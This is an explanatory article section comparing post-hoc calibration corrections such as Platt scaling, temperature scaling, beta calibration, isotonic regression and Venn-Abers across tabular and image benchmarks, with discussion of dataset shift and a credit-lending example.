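The next table shows how much each of seven corrections reduced squared error, on average, on two-class problems. The values are multiplied by 100, and a negative value means that the correction made the predictions worse. The classical models include logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and the newer ones are mostly pretrained networks such as TabICL.

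| Correction | Classical models on tables | Newer models on tables | Image networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the probability | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Platt scaling of the log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Ten bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

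On tabular data, the average gains are small and within the margin of error, which is about 0.4 for the classical models and up to 0.5 for the newer ones. The image networks gained about ten times as much. That result comes from only 13 experiments on three data sets, but it is consistent with 20 more experiments with several classes, in which temperature scaling lowered the squared error by 0.041 on average.

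Berta and colleagues also computed how often each method beat the others, counting the uncorrected model as a method. On the classical tabular problems, the uncorrected model won about half of its comparisons, and the best correction won only about 60%. On the two-class image problems, the uncorrected model won fewer than 20%.

Smooth corrections did better than corrections that assign one value to a whole bin. Across the three kinds of two-class problem, the best were Platt scaling of the log-odds, beta calibration and *quadratic scaling*, which adds a squared term to the log-odds. Platt scaling did much worse when applied to the probability instead of the log-odds, as expected when the input is already a probability.

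Whether isotonic regression improves predictions can depend on the measure. On the classical tabular models, it lowered the average squared error by 0.002 but raised the average log loss by 0.16, probably because it predicts exactly 0 and 1 at the ends of its step function. The margin of error on the log loss is as large as the increase, so a few data sets may account for most of it. Venn-Abers, which moves those extreme predictions away from 0 and 1, lowered the log loss by 0.016.

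Flexible corrections do more harm in problems with many classes. One way to apply a two-class method to these problems is to correct each class separately against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to 1. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, isotonic regression used this way raised the log loss by 4.6, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.04. Using bins with equal numbers of cases lowered the networks' accuracy by 74 percentage points, because it gave many different predictions the same value.

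Methods with more adjustable parameters can still work well. *Matrix scaling* replaces the single temperature with a table of weights linking every class to every other. Plain matrix scaling overfitted badly on the image networks, but a version with penalties suited to the number of classes and calibration cases was the best multiclass method overall.

Boosted trees can also be trained to correct predictions. On a two-class problem, their only input is the original prediction. They generally performed worse than methods designed for calibration, but CatBoost improved when Berta and colleagues made its trees smaller and forced the output to rise with the input.

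### XGBoost gained and CatBoost lost

Manokhin and Grønhaug also tested corrections on their 21 classifiers. The table shows how often each correction improved predictions on new cases. They do not report how often Platt scaling improved squared error or how often isotonic regression improved log loss, but isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse on average.

| Correction | Lower log loss | Lower squared error |
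|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| Venn-Abers | 63.2% | 54.2% |
| Platt scaling | 49.8% | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 52.5% |

The benefit depended strongly on the classifier. In the follow-up paper, Manokhin reports that Venn-Abers lowered log loss in 84.7% of the test folds for XGBoost, 63.3% for LightGBM and only 24.0% for CatBoost, whose log loss rose by 2.1% on average. The paper gives the average fall for XGBoost as 12.6% in one table and 10.8% in another, although both describe the same correction on the same 150 folds. It does not explain the difference, so the share of folds is the safer figure, since it is 84.7% in both tables. Beta calibration did slightly better than Venn-Abers for XGBoost, with an improvement in 87.3% of folds.

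Whether Venn-Abers improved CatBoost's predictions also depends on the measure. It lowered the absolute value of Spiegelhalter's Z by 32%, which suggests better calibration, but it made log loss and squared error worse. Someone who checked only Spiegelhalter's Z would have applied a correction that made the predictions less useful.

Part of this harm may come from having less training data rather than from the correction itself. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the corrected CatBoost learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one. They acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two effects. A lender with a few hundred past loans faces the same trade-off, because any loan used for calibration can't be used for training.

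### Do the two benchmarks disagree?

CalArena found no consistent gain from recalibrating classical models on tabular data, while Manokhin and Grønhaug found that beta calibration lowered log loss two times out of three. The studies differ in ways that are relevant to these contrasting results.

CalArena used tuned models, while Manokhin and Grønhaug used default settings. XGBoost's defaults leave it badly calibrated on most tables, so there is a lot of error to correct. For two-class problems, CalArena's tuning could replace default settings that overfit, and overfitting harms both the ranking of cases and the probabilities. The tuning selected models by their ranking, though, which does not guarantee good probabilities. Manokhin and Grønhaug also included some very weak models, such as naive Bayes, which left more error to correct.

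CalArena and the other study also split their data differently, but this cannot explain the other study's larger gains. CalArena compares the same trained model before and after correction. The other study trains the corrected model on less data than the uncorrected one, which should make corrections look less effective than they are.

The different measures probably explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Manokhin and Grønhaug emphasise percentage changes in log loss, which a correction can greatly reduce by making a few wrong predictions less confident. Their corrections improved squared error, which CalArena uses for its ranking, in only 52% to 58% of cases. That is close to CalArena's finding that the uncorrected classical models won about half of their comparisons.

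Platt scaling may have performed poorly in the tabular study because of the form used. Manokhin and Grønhaug define a correction as a function from probabilities to probabilities, so they may have applied Platt scaling directly to the probabilities, as the weaker version in CalArena does.

Both studies therefore support correcting a model that is clearly miscalibrated, such as XGBoost with its default settings or an overconfident image network. For a model that is already nearly calibrated, a correction is about as likely to hurt as to help. A lender can check whether a correction helps by comparing the log loss with and without it on a third set of cases, used neither for training the model nor for fitting the correction.

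### What a correction cannot add

No correction can lower the refinement error. If half of the applicants with a predicted risk of 0.8 have a true risk of 0.95 and the other half have a true risk of 0.65, the prediction is calibrated for the group but wrong for each applicant. A correction that uses only the prediction gives both halves the same value, so separating them requires a better model or more informative attributes.

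A correction that never reverses the order of two predictions can still change the standard measure of ranking, because it can create ties. Isotonic regression, for example, can give a defaulter and a good customer the same probability when the original model had ranked them correctly. Manokhin offers a proof that such corrections leave the measure unchanged, but it doesn't account for ties. In the same paper's results, Venn-Abers lowered the measure by about 0.6% on average for both XGBoost and CatBoost. Ties and the smaller training sets could both have contributed.

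### When the data change

A correction also works less well when new cases differ from the calibration set. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this by fitting temperature scaling to ordinary photographs and then distorting the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The corrected networks had a low calibration error on undistorted images, but the error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling was still considerably better than no correction. Under strong distortion, an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, was better calibrated than a network corrected by temperature scaling.

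Newer networks still have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections worked well for recent image networks when the images were mildly distorted, but could make calibration worse when the distortion was severe. The advantage of flexible methods such as isotonic regression over temperature scaling also shrank as distortion increased.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes models meet in use, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different location for wildlife cameras, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single networks, the most effective step was adding a small number of unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were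 better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Special training objectives such as label smoothing were unnecessary when predictions were corrected after training.

Better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. This may be because changed data usually make a network less accurate without making it much less confident. For example, a correction that lowers confidence enough for data from a new scanner then makes the network underconfident on data from the old one.

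Sometimes a lender knows enough about the change to adjust for it by reweighting the calibration cases. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this can work if cases with the same attributes still have the same chance of each outcome and the calibration set covers the kinds of cases that now occur. For example, a lender that starts to attract younger applicants could give more weight to the young borrowers in its calibration set, provided that the set includes some and that young borrowers still default as often as before.

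A recession breaks the first condition, because the same applicant is now more likely to default. If it changes only the proportion of defaulters, and not the characteristics of defaulters or good customers, every applicant's odds of default change by the same factor. If the default rate rises from 20% to 33%, the overall odds double from 1/4 to 1/2, so each applicant's odds double too. A calibrated prediction of 0.20 should become 0.33, and one of 0.50 should become 0.67. Temperature scaling cannot make this change, because it leaves 0.50 where it is. Platt scaling of the log-odds can, by adding log 2 to its intercept. But the lender needs recent outcomes to know the new default rate, and loans take months or years to default.
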